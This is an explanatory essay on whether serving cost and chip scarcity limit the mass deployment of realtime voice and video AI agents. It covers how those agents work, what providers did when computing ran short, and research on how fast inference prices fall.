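# Inference cost and the mass deployment of realtime multimodal AI agents

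## What realtime agents are and how they are run

A realtime multimodal agent is an AI system that takes in live speech or video, answers within about a second and can use tools. "Multimodal" means that it handles several kinds of signal (sound, images, text), and "agent" means that it can act as well as talk, for instance by changing a record in a database. Examples include ChatGPT's voice mode, the systems that now answer the phone for some restaurants and clinics, and tutors that hold spoken conversations with language learners. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, although that figure includes people who only dictate text to it.

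A company trains a model once but has to run it afresh for every user. Running the model, called inference, uses expensive chips, and a live conversation occupies them for as long as the person stays on the line. People disagree about whether this expense, or the supply of chips, will hold back the spread of realtime agents.

### One phone call

A patient calls a clinic to move her appointment. She asks for Friday, stops, and says that Thursday would be better. The agent checks the calendar, moves the appointment and tells her the new time.

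An encoder, a neural network that compresses raw signals, turns the incoming stream of the patient's voice into tokens, the small units in which a model reads and writes. A text token is a short word or a piece of one, while a sound token is a slice of time whose length varies from model to model. *Qwen3.8-Omni* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Alibaba that takes 100 measurements of the sound every second. Its encoder combines every sixteen into one token, which gives 6.25 tokens a second. At that rate, a five-second request from the patient comes to about thirty tokens, and an hour of unbroken listening comes to 22,500. For video, the system samples frames from the camera feed and a second encoder turns them into tokens. The model receives sound and pictures as a single sequence in time order.

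The model then works in two stages. In the first, prefill, it processes the clinic's instructions, the conversation so far and the patient's latest words, and the chip can handle many of these tokens at once. In the second, decode, it produces its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. The last step turns the output into sound. The time to first audio is the gap between the end of the patient's sentence and the first sound of the reply. It has to be short, because people in conversation reply to each other within a fraction of a second.

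Looking back at earlier tokens would be ruinously slow if the model had to read the whole conversation again for every token it produced. So during prefill and decode the chip stores a set of numbers for each token, its "keys" and "values", and later tokens consult this record, the KV cache, instead of the original. The saving is big enough to show up in prices: for its model gpt-realtime-2.1, OpenAI charges one-eightieth as much for sound that is already in the cache as for fresh sound. The cache has drawbacks, however. It takes up memory on the chip, and it normally grows with every second of the call. It also holds good only as long as the earlier conversation stays exactly the same. When a long call comes close to the most that a model can take in, the operator has to condense the older part, and then, as Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice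 AI*, explain, the old cache becomes useless and the model needs a new prefill. (Justin Uberti and Zahan Malkani are engineers at OpenAI.)

The agent has no direct access to the clinic's diary. To move a patient's booking to Thursday, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and fills in the details, such as the patient and the new day. The clinic's software checks that the caller may make the change and has confirmed it, then updates the diary. The result goes back to the model as more input tokens, and the model decodes the sentence that the patient hears.

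Several things can go wrong at this point, and OpenAI uses a similar case to instruct developers. If the caller has switched from Friday to Thursday, the software must discard any result from the Friday request. The agent may announce a booking only after the booking system has confirmed it. If a reply gets lost, the software must check whether the first attempt went through before trying again, to avoid booking the patient twice. The model doesn't handle any of this, so the clinic or its supplier has to write and maintain the code, however little the model costs to run.

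### Three designs

The oldest way to build a voice agent is the cascade, in which a speech-to-text model transcribes what the person said, a language model writes an answer, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. Each model waits for the one before it, so the delays add up, and the transcript loses nonverbal information such as tone and pacing. Coordinating the three models also takes developers effort. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) quotes a customer that handles patients' calls and deleted 23,000 lines of code when it gave up its cascade.

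The turn-based speech model came next, and ChatGPT users met it as Advanced Voice Mode. A single model takes in sound and produces sound, so it keeps the tone and answers sooner. But the large model cannot begin its reply until a small separate program, the turn detector, judges that the person has finished speaking, mostly by detecting silence. An early guess cuts the speaker off, and a late one makes the agent seem slow. The detector can easily misjudge a patient who says "Friday", pauses, and then says "no, Thursday". OpenAI still uses this design in gpt-realtime-2.1, which it released on 6 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*.

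Two days later it launched GPT-Live, a full-duplex model, which is a newer type that listens and speaks at the same time. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, stay quiet, interrupt or call a tool, so it does not need a turn detector to tell it when to start. It can say "mhmm" while the patient thinks. Kyutai, a French laboratory, had released a full-duplex model called Moshi in 2024, but GPT-Live brought the design to a mass audience, first in ChatGPT and then, from 10 September 2026, in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on its models. Since 2 November, API customers have been able to have GPT-Live place phone calls as well as answer them. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that GPT-Live interrupted its learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems did.

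A model that reacts many times a second has little time for complex reasoning, so OpenAI has GPT-Live handle only the conversation. When a request needs reasoning, a search or a tool, GPT-Live passes it to a second model, the backend, and keeps talking. OpenAI calls this delegation. In ChatGPT, the backend at launch was GPT-5.5, one of the company's general-purpose models. Developers who use the API choose their own backend, which might be a small, cheap model for appointments, a large one for complicated complaints, or an agent that they run themselves. In the clinic example, the backend would issue the tool call, and the patient could mention that she prefers mornings while the diary search was still running. GPT-Live would then put the result into its own words.

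The split makes the agent smarter, but one call now uses two models. The voice model can cover a short wait with small talk but not a long one, so Uberti and Malkani's team opens a session with the backend model as soon as the voice session starts. Their system prefills the backend session with the opening context and keeps it available until the conversation ends, even if the user never asks for anything difficult.

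GPT-Live is not fully multimodal. The version that developers can buy accepts only sound and text, and OpenAI's reference page, *GPT-Live 1*, lists images and video as unsupported. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, which OpenAI opened to developers on 19 November 2026, has the same limitation, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*) reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). An application that needs to process images or video has to send them to another model. In ChatGPT, GPT-Live also started without video or screen sharing, and users who wanted them had to go back to the older voice modes. Other systems do accept live pictures. Google's Gemini Live works with a phone's camera, and Alibaba has released open-source software for building agents that watch and listen on top of Qwen3.8-Omni. But most of the public detail about running such agents at scale concerns voice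 and may not apply to video.

### Cost, price and capacity

When people say that AI is "expensive", they can easily confuse its serving cost with its price. The serving cost is what the operator spends on chips, power and overhead to run the model. The price is what the customer pays, which can be higher or lower than the serving cost. For example, people on ChatGPT's free plan pay nothing for a smaller version of GPT-Live, but OpenAI still pays to run it. OpenAI charges developers $0.05 a minute for the voice part of GPT-Live and bills the backend's work separately. That rate alone is not enough to tell whether OpenAI makes a profit on the minute. A price may fall because computing gets cheaper, or because the operator accepts a thinner margin or is competing for customers.

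Capacity is how much output all existing chips could produce per second for a given model. It depends heavily on batch size, the number of users whose requests a system processes together. At each decoding step, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A larger batch shares that fetch among more users, though each of them may wait longer for each token.

Live conversation makes capacity harder to manage because callers, unlike documents waiting to be summarised, can't be queued overnight. Uberti, who heads OpenAI's work on realtime AI, told InfoQ (*OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction*, 2026) that every GPT-Live session reserves capacity on one particular running copy of the model. If that copy has to shut down, or the conversation outgrows it, the system prepares another copy and runs both before switching over, so the caller briefly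 uses capacity on both.

Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI fed it a growing share of real ChatGPT voice traffic and discarded the output. The test showed that graphics chips were not the only limit. A supporting component filled up sooner than load tests had predicted, requests queued behind it, and delays compounded. Uberti and Malkani's team stopped measuring capacity in requests per chip and began measuring how many simultaneous sessions the whole system could sustain with every slice of sound on time. OpenAI also limits developers by simultaneous sessions, and the GPT-Live 1 reference page lists limits from 25 for the smallest paying accounts to 500 for the largest.

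The natural unit for comparing agents is the session-hour, which is one hour of one person's live connection, including silence. Silence counts because a full-duplex model keeps processing sound when nobody is speaking. Developers can now limit this processing with a standby mode, which OpenAI introduced alongside GPT-Live-1.1 for both versions. After 5 to 60 seconds of silence, a threshold set by the developer, the model stops computing but the connection stays open, and the voice charge drops by 60% until somebody speaks. A quiet hour can therefore cost a good deal less than a talkative hour with the same agent.

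### What would count as a bottleneck

The cost of running the model is only one of the things that might hold a clinic back. The clinic also has to trust the agent with its diary and connect it to the booking software, and patients have to stay on the line. The bottleneck is the factor that would speed the spread of agents most if it were relaxed and everything else stayed the same. To find it, one can compare how many session-hours each change would add on its own if the price of a call fell by half, the agent made half as many mistakes, or connecting it took a day instead of several months.

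Nobody can run this experiment directly, and the answer depends somewhat on how large a change one imagines in each factor. The factors can also interact. A lower price may have almost no effect while the agent still gets bookings wrong, and a large effect once it stops. The test identifies the limiting factor at a given moment, and easing that factor can make another one the limit.

The importance of serving cost probably varies by use and by country. An agent on a clinic's phone line does work that the clinic would otherwise pay a person to do, so a few dollars an hour may hardly matter next to the cost of a wrong booking. A free companion app whose users chat for hours brings in very little per session-hour, so the serving cost could decide whether the product exists. Countries differ in wages and in how well the models speak the local language. OpenAI acknowledged at GPT-Live's launch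 that the model had a foreign accent or gaps in its fluency in some languages, and a price cut would not bring in many callers where those languages are spoken. That can change within months, as GPT-Live-1.1 already pronounces several languages better than its predecessor.

People hold roughly three views on what limits the mass deployment of realtime agents. Some think it is serving cost and scarce chips, because live sessions tie up hardware that the industry cannot supply fast enough. Others agree that running costs are a constraint today but expect them to fall so quickly that they will soon stop mattering. A third group thinks the limits are instead what agents can reliably do, whether people will tolerate them, and how slow they are to install.

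## The view that serving cost and scarce chips set the pace

The people who argue most forcefully that AI is short of computing power usually discuss chips and data centres for AI in general, and rarely mention live agents. This section applies their arguments to voice and video agents. It draws mainly on Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who led work on computing at RAND's centre on AI and co-founded the research group Epoch AI; Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis; and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer.

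### The argument

In an interview for Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Heim points out that ordinary online services can charge everyone the same monthly fee because a heavy user costs the company little more than a light user. Someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs roughly ten times as much. Growth in users and growth in use per person also multiply, so if ten times as many people each used AI ten times as heavily, providers would need close to a hundred times as much computing.

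Live conversation makes the problem worse. Someone who types a question to a chatbot uses its chips briefly, and reading the answer costs the provider nothing more, but a voice session ties up capacity even while the person thinks. OpenAI's terms illustrate how badly a flat fee fits this kind of use. Its $100-a-month Pro plan allows up to 15 hours of voice a day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*, while large companies on usage-based contracts pay $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour. At the company rate, a subscriber who talked for the full 15 hours each day would use up the month's fee on the third day. Hardly anyone talks that much, and the price is not the serving cost. But a flat fee loses the most money on the people who would most like an agent to talk to all day, and many of them pay nothing.

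A provider could write off these losses as marketing if chips were plentiful, but Friar says they are not. At a conference in early June 2026, she called computing "a very scarce resource" and defended OpenAI's heavy advance purchases by saying that "in '26 we still won't have enough compute" (Estrada, *OpenAI CFO*, 2026). She said energy, land, permits, memory and skilled people were also in short supply. Friar has an interest in this account because critics had attacked those purchases as reckless. Five weeks earlier, she had described a "vertical wall of demand" while answering concerns that OpenAI was missing internal targets (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products*, 2026). Outsiders see a shortage too, though. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla estimates for Epoch AI that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

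The part of this view that matters most for live agents is Patel's argument that companies earning more from computing power outbid those earning less. The industry often measures computing by the electricity it draws. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, Patel puts the basic cost of a megawatt at $10 million to $15 million a year and says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. A company earning that much can pay far above the usual rent and still profit. SpaceX had built data centres before finding customers for them, and Patel says it could then charge Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a megawatt. He estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30% of the world's new AI computing in 2026 and expects them to take 40% to 50% in 2027.

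Companies are bidding for older chips as well. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel explained in March that many rental contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip several years old, were short, and that when one ends the chip goes to whoever will pay most. An H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and some AI labs had signed new contracts at up to $2.40. A start-up that runs its own voice model on rented chips would have to compete with those bids when its contract came up for renewal.

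Scarcity also weakens the link between cost and price. SemiAnalysis reports that profit margins on inference rose from under 40% to over 70% within a few months, even though the average price of a token fell sharply. Serving costs fell even faster, and sellers kept the difference. So while chips are short, the price a clinic or language learner pays for a live agent may not fall as much as the cost of running it.

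One voice session running day and night at $3 an hour brings in about $26,000 a year, counting only the voice charge. A megawatt would need about 570 such sessions around the clock to cover a cost of $15 million, and about 1,900 to match the $50 million that Patel gives for Anthropic. People talk mostly in the daytime, so the chips would have to handle considerably more sessions than that at the peak. Free sessions bring in nothing except perhaps some advertising. On this argument, consumer voice and video agents get chips last, even when the models work well.

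### What providers did when they ran short

Heim thinks that prices will have to rise eventually, but that for now companies prefer limits because then everybody gets some service. Anthropic's changes to Claude's limits in March 2026 fit this pattern. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled how much people could use Claude outside the busiest weekday hours, 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time, according to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*. Before the offer ended, it also made the five-hour allowance run out faster during those hours on its free, Pro and Max plans, but left weekly allowances the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 March that an Anthropic employee had said on X that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before, but only around 2% of those on the most expensive Max plan.

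A company gains little by moving people to quieter hours unless its chips are full for part of the day, so the practice is fairly direct evidence of a shortage. It would work badly for live agents, since callers can't wait for a quieter hour.

Google capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded what it could supply, and Meta told its staff to save tokens, Constantin wrote on 28 June, citing the *Financial Times* (*Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, 2026). Marketing might explain a cap on free users, but it can't explain one on a customer that could afford more.

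On 17 May, Google switched the public Gemini app to limits based on how much computing each request takes. People without a subscription get the standard allowance, and subscribers get from twice to eighty times as much. Users complained within days, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini's new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026). On an earlier help page, Google warned that if capacity changed, people without one of the two more expensive plans might face limits first. The page listed daily allowances for images, video clips and research reports but no separate one for Gemini Live.

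The shortage also affected companies outside the United States. On 17 November, Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* reported that users of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek were hitting new daily quotas, some after less than two hours. They saw a notice that gave busy servers as the reason.

People who hold this view often cite the closing of Sora, OpenAI's app for generating short videos. OpenAI announced the decision on 24 March 2026 and shut the app on 26 April, with developer access due to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company did not say that Sora cost too much to run. In CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, its spokesperson referred only to a time when "we focus and compute demand grows". Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up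 resources* (2026) put the cost at about $1 million a day. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted the computing for coding tools and business customers, which is consistent with Patel's argument.

But Sora's downloads had also dropped 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, cited industry sources who thought it lagged behind rival models. OpenAI might have kept giving chips to a more popular app. Sora also made clips on request rather than running live sessions, so it is at best a parallel for costly consumer media in general.

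The closest evidence on live agents is in ChatGPT's usage limits. In August 2026 OpenAI began to allow free users unlimited text messages, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT*, a guide to the free plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed unlimited everyday text chat in November, but voice had a separate limit. Free users got an unspecified "limited" amount of GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, the smaller of the two current voice models. In any 24-hour period, Go subscribers got three hours of Quip and Plus subscribers got three hours of the full model. The $200 Pro plan had no fixed limit. Go subscribers had access to the full model until 9 September, when OpenAI moved them to the smaller one.

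Free ChatGPT users can type without limit, but their talking time is capped. That is what one would expect if an hour of live speech costs much more to serve than an hour of typing. It is weaker evidence that chips are short. Even with plenty of chips, a company has to cap a free service somewhere, and keeping the better version for subscribers is an old way to sell subscriptions. Most subscribers also probably never reach their own cap, because few people want to talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours a day.

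Live video is less widely available than voice. ChatGPT's Live mode still lacks camera and screen sharing, and on 11 December 2026 OpenAI will retire Advanced, the older mode that offers them to eligible subscribers. Unless OpenAI adds them to Live first, ChatGPT will then have no live camera. OpenAI has not said that it is rationing video, though pictures add tokens to every second of a session. In July it said it was working to bring both features to Live "soon", and they may simply not be ready.

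### Would more chips reach live agents?

Rationing shows that computing is scarce at present prices, but live agents might not get more of it if supply grew. Patel himself says that the leading labs use about 40% of their computing to serve customers and the rest for research and training, and he expects the customers' share to shrink even as each megawatt earns more. He thinks the labs would rather "go build AGI, because it's way more profitable" than collect the extra revenue now. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Anthropic's computing kept growing in mid-2026 after its monthly gains in revenue had levelled off, which he takes as evidence that a rising share of each new megawatt goes to research.

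If Patel is right, an extra megawatt goes first to research, then to customers who pay well, such as programmers, and only much later to free voice chat. A modest increase in the world's chips might then add very few session-hours of live conversation, even though chips are the limiting resource. Labs are already fighting internally over computing power. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026), executives were stepping in personally by October over which projects should have priority.

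A defender of the view can reply that a modest increase in chip supply is the wrong test. High rents keep low-paying uses out, and rents depend on how badly the highest bidders need chips. Patel says almost anyone can make money at $10 million to $15 million a megawatt by renting a rack of chips and serving a model whose weights are free to download. Far fewer can at $25 million to $50 million. If enough new supply brought rents back to the lower range, those uses would become viable again, even if the big labs still took the largest share. This seems right as economics, but it makes the claim depend on a large expansion of supply, and it leaves open how many people would want live agents once they were affordable.

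Free text chat is a bigger problem for the bidding argument. If computing simply went to whoever paid most, free text chat should have been among the first services cut, but OpenAI made it unlimited in the middle of the shortage. The company evidently values free users for more than this month's revenue, since some of them will subscribe and the free plan carries advertising in certain countries. The same reasons apply to free voice users. So if OpenAI still limits free voice, the likelier cause is what an hour of it costs to serve, and that cost supports the view better than bidding for chips does.

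Competition for chips may be easing. On 30 November, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, published a few days later, cited brokers who suspect that some AI start-ups rented more than they could use. These are early signs from a handful of companies. Parekh also links the spare capacity in America to new curbs on Chinese firms that had been renting Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, so computing could become easier to find in the United States but harder to find for companies like DeepSeek. If American rents keep falling and chips were holding live agents back, OpenAI should soon raise the voice allowance for free users and bring back the camera.

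## The view that costs fall too fast to matter for long

Someone can accept that chips are scarce and that live conversation is expensive to serve, and still think neither will matter for long. The price of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped so quickly that a service that loses money this year could be cheap to run in two years.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the general case for this view. It replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had argued that running costs are a more lasting burden on AI than training costs because they recur with every use. Epoch AI grants that the newest abilities are expensive at first, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. At a factor of ten, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

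Appenzeller (2024) applied the same reasoning to voice in *Welcome to LLMflation*, an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He called a simple voice assistant "essentially free from an inference perspective" and calculated that a model as good as GPT-3 could process a year of someone's words, at ten hours of talking a day, for about $2. *Falling LLM Token Prices and What They Mean for AI Companies* recommends that developers design for future prices as well as today's.

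### How researchers measure the fall

Price lists don't show much of the fall in cost, because a company can replace a model with a better one at the same price. Researchers therefore track the lowest price of a fixed level of performance, called the price at constant quality. They choose a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test questions, and record the price of each later model that matches or beats that score for less than any earlier one.

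In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4 scored 33% and cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023. A year later Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for $0.50, and in December 2024 Phi 4 scored 53% for $0.12. A trend line through these and similar models gives a 40-fold fall in price per year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest trends began after January 2024, so they are based on little more than a year of prices.

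Epoch AI left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they use far more tokens and their price per token therefore understates what they cost to use. Later studies multiplied the price of a token by the number of tokens a model needed to finish the test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, used this method with the cheapest seller's price for each model from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the cost of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and software benchmarks fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The software result is weak because it rests on 19 models and is statistically compatible with no fall in cost.

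Costs fell faster in other series. On WeirdML, a test of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Matching GPT-4 cost about 60 cents a task at the start and about a seventh of a cent at the end. The most recent of these studies, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), measured the cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and found a fall of about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of a model in OpenAI's o3 series that needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in early 2025. Within 18 months, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

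The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, perhaps because the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until rivals catch up. OpenAI launched GPT-Live only in July 2026, so if full-duplex speech follows the same pattern, its steepest price cuts should come within the next year.

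### A much slower estimate

The fixed-score method follows the cheapest model that passes a test, and most buyers don't use that model. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to measure the whole market instead. Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to give each model a single capability rating, joined the ratings to posted prices, and estimated monthly changes in the price of a given capability. That price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the ratings give estimates from about 30% to about 60% a year.

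Almost all of the fall in prices came from new models. Models already on the market dropped in price by only about 7% a year. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, because cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano went on sale around then. A developer who builds a phone agent on one model and never switches will therefore see very little of the fall, and switching means testing the agent again.

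Zhu also found no fall from January to July 2026. The margin of error is wide enough to allow a modest fall, but a pause would fit the evidence that sellers were keeping their savings as profit while chips were short. The cheapest options kept improving in those months, as GPT-5.6 Luna shows.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses a similar method but gives more weight to the models that people use most, and estimates the fall at 71% a year. Both estimates, like the fixed-score studies, are for text. Zhu leaves out audio and video but mentions an OECD index covering several kinds of model, which fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

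All these studies find that price at constant quality falls, but they imply very different waits for a buyer. Suppose an hour of live voice costs $3 and becomes affordable for some use at 30 cents. That takes about eleven months at Roodman's rate, a little under two years at a 71% annual decline, and about four and a half years at Zhu's rate. Two years is a short delay for a clinic planning its phone system, but a start-up with eighteen months of funding may run out of money first.

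### Which savings reach speech and video

How fast live agents get cheaper depends on why text models got cheaper. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many firms compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year across all models and 4.6 among open ones, which suggests that shrinking profit margins explain only a small part of the fall on that test. After also removing the effect of cheaper chips, they found that the cost still fell about threefold a year, which they credit to better models and software. On mathematics, the gap between open and closed models was much wider, so competition may have mattered more there.

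Most of that improvement probably comes from smaller models. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the cost of running a model with one trillion parameters to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030, or about 37% a year. That is far slower than five or ten times a year, because Gartner holds the model's size fixed while the other studies hold its performance fixed. Developers can now get the performance of an old large model from a new small one, for example through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one's answers and reasoning. Appenzeller noted in 2024 that a model with one billion parameters could beat one with 175 billion from three years before.

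This saving carries over to live agents, most easily to the backend. A developer who uses GPT-Live can replace the model that searches the clinic's diary with a smaller one and keep the same voice model. OpenAI already offers a smaller version of the voice model too, but a model that has to react many times a second is unlikely to be very large, so shrinking it may save less. Epoch AI also suspects that below a certain size a model can't be generally capable, however well it is distilled, and notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. On a phone line, bad connections and callers who change their minds mid-sentence would quickly expose that brittleness.

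Shorter answers are the second large source of savings in text, but they mostly don't help with speech. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. A voice model has to process all the audio for as long as the call lasts, so an hour of listening produces the same number of tokens however capable the model is. Engineers can reduce that number only by making each token cover more time. OpenAI's 2024 prices implied ten tokens per second of the caller's speech, and Qwen3.8-Omni uses 6.25. For video, they can sample fewer frames or use fewer tokens per frame, but the agent may then miss something the user is holding up to the camera.

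Better serving software lowers the cost of speech as well as text. With speculative decoding, for example, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Compressing the KV cache also helps, and matters more for a long call than for a short question. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that such gains have a ceiling because each removes a particular kind of waste, which can be removed only once. Voice also gains less from batching than text does, because the need for quick replies limits how many live sessions a chip can serve together.

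Better chips make every kind of model cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, better chips alone would take almost six years to cut a cost tenfold.

### What happened to voice prices

When OpenAI opened its Realtime API in October 2024, it charged developers $100 per million tokens of incoming audio and $200 per million tokens of outgoing audio, which it estimated at about $0.06 for a minute of listening and $0.24 for a minute of talking. A call in which the patient and the agent each spoke half the time therefore cost about $0.15 a minute for new audio. A month after the launch, Appenzeller called a voice assistant essentially free, but he had priced a weak model reading text, which is a much smaller job than holding a conversation.

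In December 2024 OpenAI cut its audio rates by 60%, which brought the same call down to $0.06 a minute. The gpt-realtime model, released in August 2025, cost another 20% less, or just under $0.05 a minute. GPT-Live was added to the API in September 2026 at $0.05 a minute plus the cost of the backend. The price of the best voice model fell threefold in its first eleven months and did not fall further over the next year.

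Long calls got cheaper by much more than that. A turn-based model takes in the whole conversation again for every reply, and at the 2024 launch developers paid the full rate each time. In a ten-minute call with twenty replies, the repeated audio would have cost several times as much as the new audio. OpenAI then introduced a discount for cached audio, and by August 2025 the cached rate had fallen to its current level, one-eightieth of the rate for new audio. By this estimate, the ten-minute call became more than ten times cheaper in under a year. That is close to the rate Roodman found for text, though well short of the fastest falls in Epoch AI's six-benchmark study. But most of the saving came from caching, and OpenAI can't repeat it because the charge for cached audio is already close to zero.

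Voice models seem to have improved since August 2025 even though the price has stayed flat. GPT-Live costs about as much per minute as gpt-realtime did, and Speak's drop in interruptions suggests that it handles conversation better. Zhu describes the same pattern in text, where each new model offers more for about the price of the model it surpasses. OpenAI's small voice models also followed this pattern. The one released in December 2024 and its successor of October 2025 both cost $10 per million input audio tokens and $20 per million output audio tokens, a tenth of what the large model cost at launch. If the small model of 2025 is as good as the large one of 2024, the price of that quality fell tenfold in a year. To confirm this, someone would have to run both on a fixed test of spoken conversation and track the cost, as Epoch AI does with science questions.

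A clinic that waited a year, then, got a better agent for the same money. It could have got a cheaper one only if it was content with the old quality.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The most common objection to this view is that many buyers aren't content with the old quality. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that the prices of economy models halve about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.6, while flagship prices hardly fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are bigger and reason for longer. Buyers seem to spend most of their savings on better models. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the average price people paid per token fell only 17% a year, even though the price of a given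 capability fell 71%.

Nobody has to buy the newest model, and a small one may already be good enough for backend tasks such as moving an appointment from Friday to Thursday, which need no advanced reasoning. Operators have a stronger reason to pay for the best voice model, because callers notice at once when an agent interrupts them or mishears a name. The price these operators pay will start to fall when some voice model is good enough that they stop upgrading.

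A related objection is that agents do more work per task. Gartner estimates that an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot. In August 2026 it forecast that the inference cost of each agentic workflow, meaning a job that an AI carries out in several steps, would rise more than fivefold through 2028. Because this is a forecast of cost, it already allows for cheaper tokens. Gartner published it in a press release without explaining how it reached the number, so it's hard to know how much weight to give it.

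A better answer is that the jobs are growing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that, within the range of what a model can do, a bigger task takes more tokens much as it takes a person more hours, so the cost stays a constant share of what the person would cost. If a phone agent that used to move appointments now also sorts out the patient's insurance, its bill goes up, but it also saves more staff time. Zhu found no reliable evidence that the price of a completed task has fallen at constant quality. But Zhu's token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to earlier months, and cover few of the cheapest models. Roodman's figures count the tokens for each question and show a steep fall in price when the difficulty stays the same.

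Live agents are also partly protected from rising costs because the number of sound tokens depends on how long the call lasts. A more complicated request adds little to the voice bill unless it makes the call longer, but it does give the backend more work. Suppose the voice costs five cents a minute and the backend one cent. If the backend became five times as expensive, the whole call would go from six cents a minute to ten, a rise of two-thirds. In a call where the backend accounts for most of the cost, such as a technical support call that involves searching through manuals, the total would rise almost as fast as Gartner predicts.

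### Prices below cost

Investor subsidies might also explain part of the fall in prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell more than 40-fold in two years, to less than $1.50 per million output tokens, and argues that sellers with spare capacity were running models at a loss to win customers. If so, prices could go back up. In January 2026 Gartner predicted that the cost of each customer service problem resolved by generative AI will rise past $3 by 2030, more than many companies pay for a human agent abroad. Its reasons include more expensive data centres, more complex cases and AI companies' shift from subsidised growth to profit.

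Some low prices have been introductory. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised that of V4 Flash in August 2026, both after many customers had adopted the models. But a general subsidy doesn't fit the rest of the evidence well. SemiAnalysis found that profit margins on inference rose in 2026 while the average token got cheaper. Companies that host open models have also cut their prices steeply, and they have less reason to sell at a loss, since a customer can move the same model to another host in an afternoon. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that thinner margins explained the price declines in its six-benchmark study, though it did not model the causes directly.

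Open models also limit how far prices could rebound. Once a downloadable model reaches a given level of performance, customers can always switch to it for roughly the cost of the chips. In text, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so this limit applies to all but the most recent gains in performance. In speech, it depends on whether open full-duplex models, of which Moshi was an early example, keep pace with GPT-Live.

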